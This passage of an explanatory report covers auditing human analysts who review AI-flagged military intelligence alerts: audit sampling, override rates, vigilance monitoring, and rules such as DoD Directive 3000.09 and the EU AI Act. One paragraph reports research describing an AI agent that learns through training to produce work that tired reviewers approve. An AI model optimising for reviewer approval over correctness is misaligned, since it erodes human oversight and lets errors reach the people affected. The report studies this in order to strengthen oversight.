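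A unit could spend most of its audit time on segments near the threshold and the rest on a random sample of those further below it. To estimate the total missed, it would weight each target found by the number of segments that the checked segment represents. If the auditor checks all 400 segments near the threshold and 100 of the remaining 9,382, a target from the first group counts as one and a target from the second as about 94. Because a single find in the second group raises the estimate so much, the unit should combine several months of results before drawing conclusions.

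Alerts that an analyst opened and dismissed are much easier to audit. The fresh analyst in the earlier example dismisses about 183 alerts, of which two or three are real. A second reader who checks 50 of them at random has about a 60% chance of seeing at least one real target. The check takes less than 40 minutes. The second reader should not know what the first one decided, so the unit should mix in some alerts that the first reader confirmed.

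Audits also protect the classifier if the service retrains it on analysts' decisions. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tired people approve an agent's work, developers treat the approvals as successes, and training makes the agent better at producing work that tired people approve. A launcher that an analyst wrongly dismissed would likewise become a training example of "no target". The service can correct some of these examples with the independent labels from an audit.

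### Override rates and review times

The override rate is the share of recommendations that analysts reject. It is easy to collect but as hard to interpret as the share they confirm. The two teams in this table have the same override rate.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Good machine, attentive reviewer | Weaker machine, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 16 | 17 |
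| Right ones rejected | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 4 | 83 |

Planted errors would separate the two quickly, since the first reviewer rejects 80% of wrong recommendations and the second 17%.

Changes in override rates over time are not much easier to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who disagree with an agent less as a session goes on may be giving in to it. But the students in the two-hour drone simulation rejected more of the software's right answers as they tired, so an alarm that went off only when overrides fell would have missed their decline.

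Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. Short reviews alone are weak evidence of inattention. The airport screeners made decisions faster the longer they worked, but at low and average loads their detection did not fall significantly. A supervisor who treated speed as a sign of inattention would have interrupted many people who were working well. Very short times are stronger evidence, because nobody can examine an unfamiliar vehicle in half a second.

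Any such number loses its value once people have a reason to improve it. An analyst who knows that the unit tracks review times can leave an alert open while doing something else, and one who needs a higher override rate can reject a few doubtful items. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also recommend that employers drop output targets that discourage careful checking and ensure that reviewers don't benefit from approving the work. On a watch, the officer who wants a strike to go ahead should therefore not be the person who verifies the target.

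### Monitoring tired analysts

Sleep records and alertness tests measure a possible cause of errors. Sleep records from a wrist-worn monitor would make a fatigue model more accurate, but they would show an employer what people do at night. A reaction test before a shift is less intrusive, but it can't show how alert somebody will be eight hours later. The short test that French and colleagues used also did not predict how well people watched video.

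A test can also reduce the alertness it measures. In the laboratory part of *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020), 13 students pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. They were significantly slower by the ninth minute than in the first.

Sebastiani and colleagues wanted to track alertness continuously from brain activity, so they recorded electrical signals from the scalps of ten professional air traffic controllers who supervised simulated traffic in 45-minute sessions. Their software distinguished "high" from "low" vigilance with up to 84% accuracy and was only slightly less accurate with two electrodes.

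For the controllers, however, these labels were based on elapsed time. The team trained the software to tell the first five minutes of a 15-minute session from the last five, and asked the controllers questions only in the first part. The software may therefore have learned to recognise the passage of time, or the effect of being asked a question, instead of a state in which controllers miss things. The students provide a better check, because the team also measured their reaction times. These correlated at −0.24 with the students' vigilance scores, so the scores explained only about 6% of the variation in speed.

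Even a monitor that is 84% accurate would raise many false alarms. If analysts were inattentive in one five-minute period out of ten, and the monitor was equally accurate whether or not they were attentive, nearly two thirds of its warnings would be false.

These systems also collect intimate information. Mitchell and colleagues call even the tracking of overrides and review times workplace surveillance, and warn that employers could use the data in performance evaluations. Brain signals are more personal, and an analyst might worry that a record of drowsiness would affect a promotion or a security clearance. A service would need strong evidence that the monitor predicts missed targets to justify collecting this data. Hidden test items measure missed targets directly, without collecting data about an analyst's body or private life, and a unit can pool the results so that they don't identify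 anyone.

### What the rules require

The best-known US rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, applies to weapons. Its January 2023 version requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that operators can readily understand. It does not define "appropriate" by how many decisions a person makes in an hour or how long they spend on each. A classifier that flags footage for an analyst is not itself a weapon system, so the directive may not apply to the analyst's work, even if a strike later depends on it.

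The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed, covers more intelligence work because it applies to weapons and also to systems that support decisions or combine surveillance data. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve these systems to understand their limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not mention staffing or working hours.

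The European Union's AI Act is the most specific of the three about human reviewers. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain that Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people.

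Laux and Ruschemeier object that this division doesn't match the causes of automation bias, which also depends on people's motivation and on how their organisation runs. The supplier controls neither, yet it alone has the duty concerning awareness. They also expect the duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer followed the machine too readily requires knowing the right answer. Awareness may not be enough either. In the earlier example of a lecture on automation bias, the analyst accepted fewer wrong labels but made more errors overall.

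For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is close to a staffing rule, but the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities and doesn't limit how many matches a pair may check in a shift.

Most intelligence work falls outside the Act because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a public body or a private contractor. The Act could apply to a police force's use of the same software for ordinary criminal investigations.

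None of the three documents sets a maximum shift, a minimum break or a limit on the number of alerts an analyst may review. Each service makes those decisions, subject to any general employment rules that bind it. Nothing in the documents would prevent the US Air Force, for example, from returning its analysts to 12-hour shifts.
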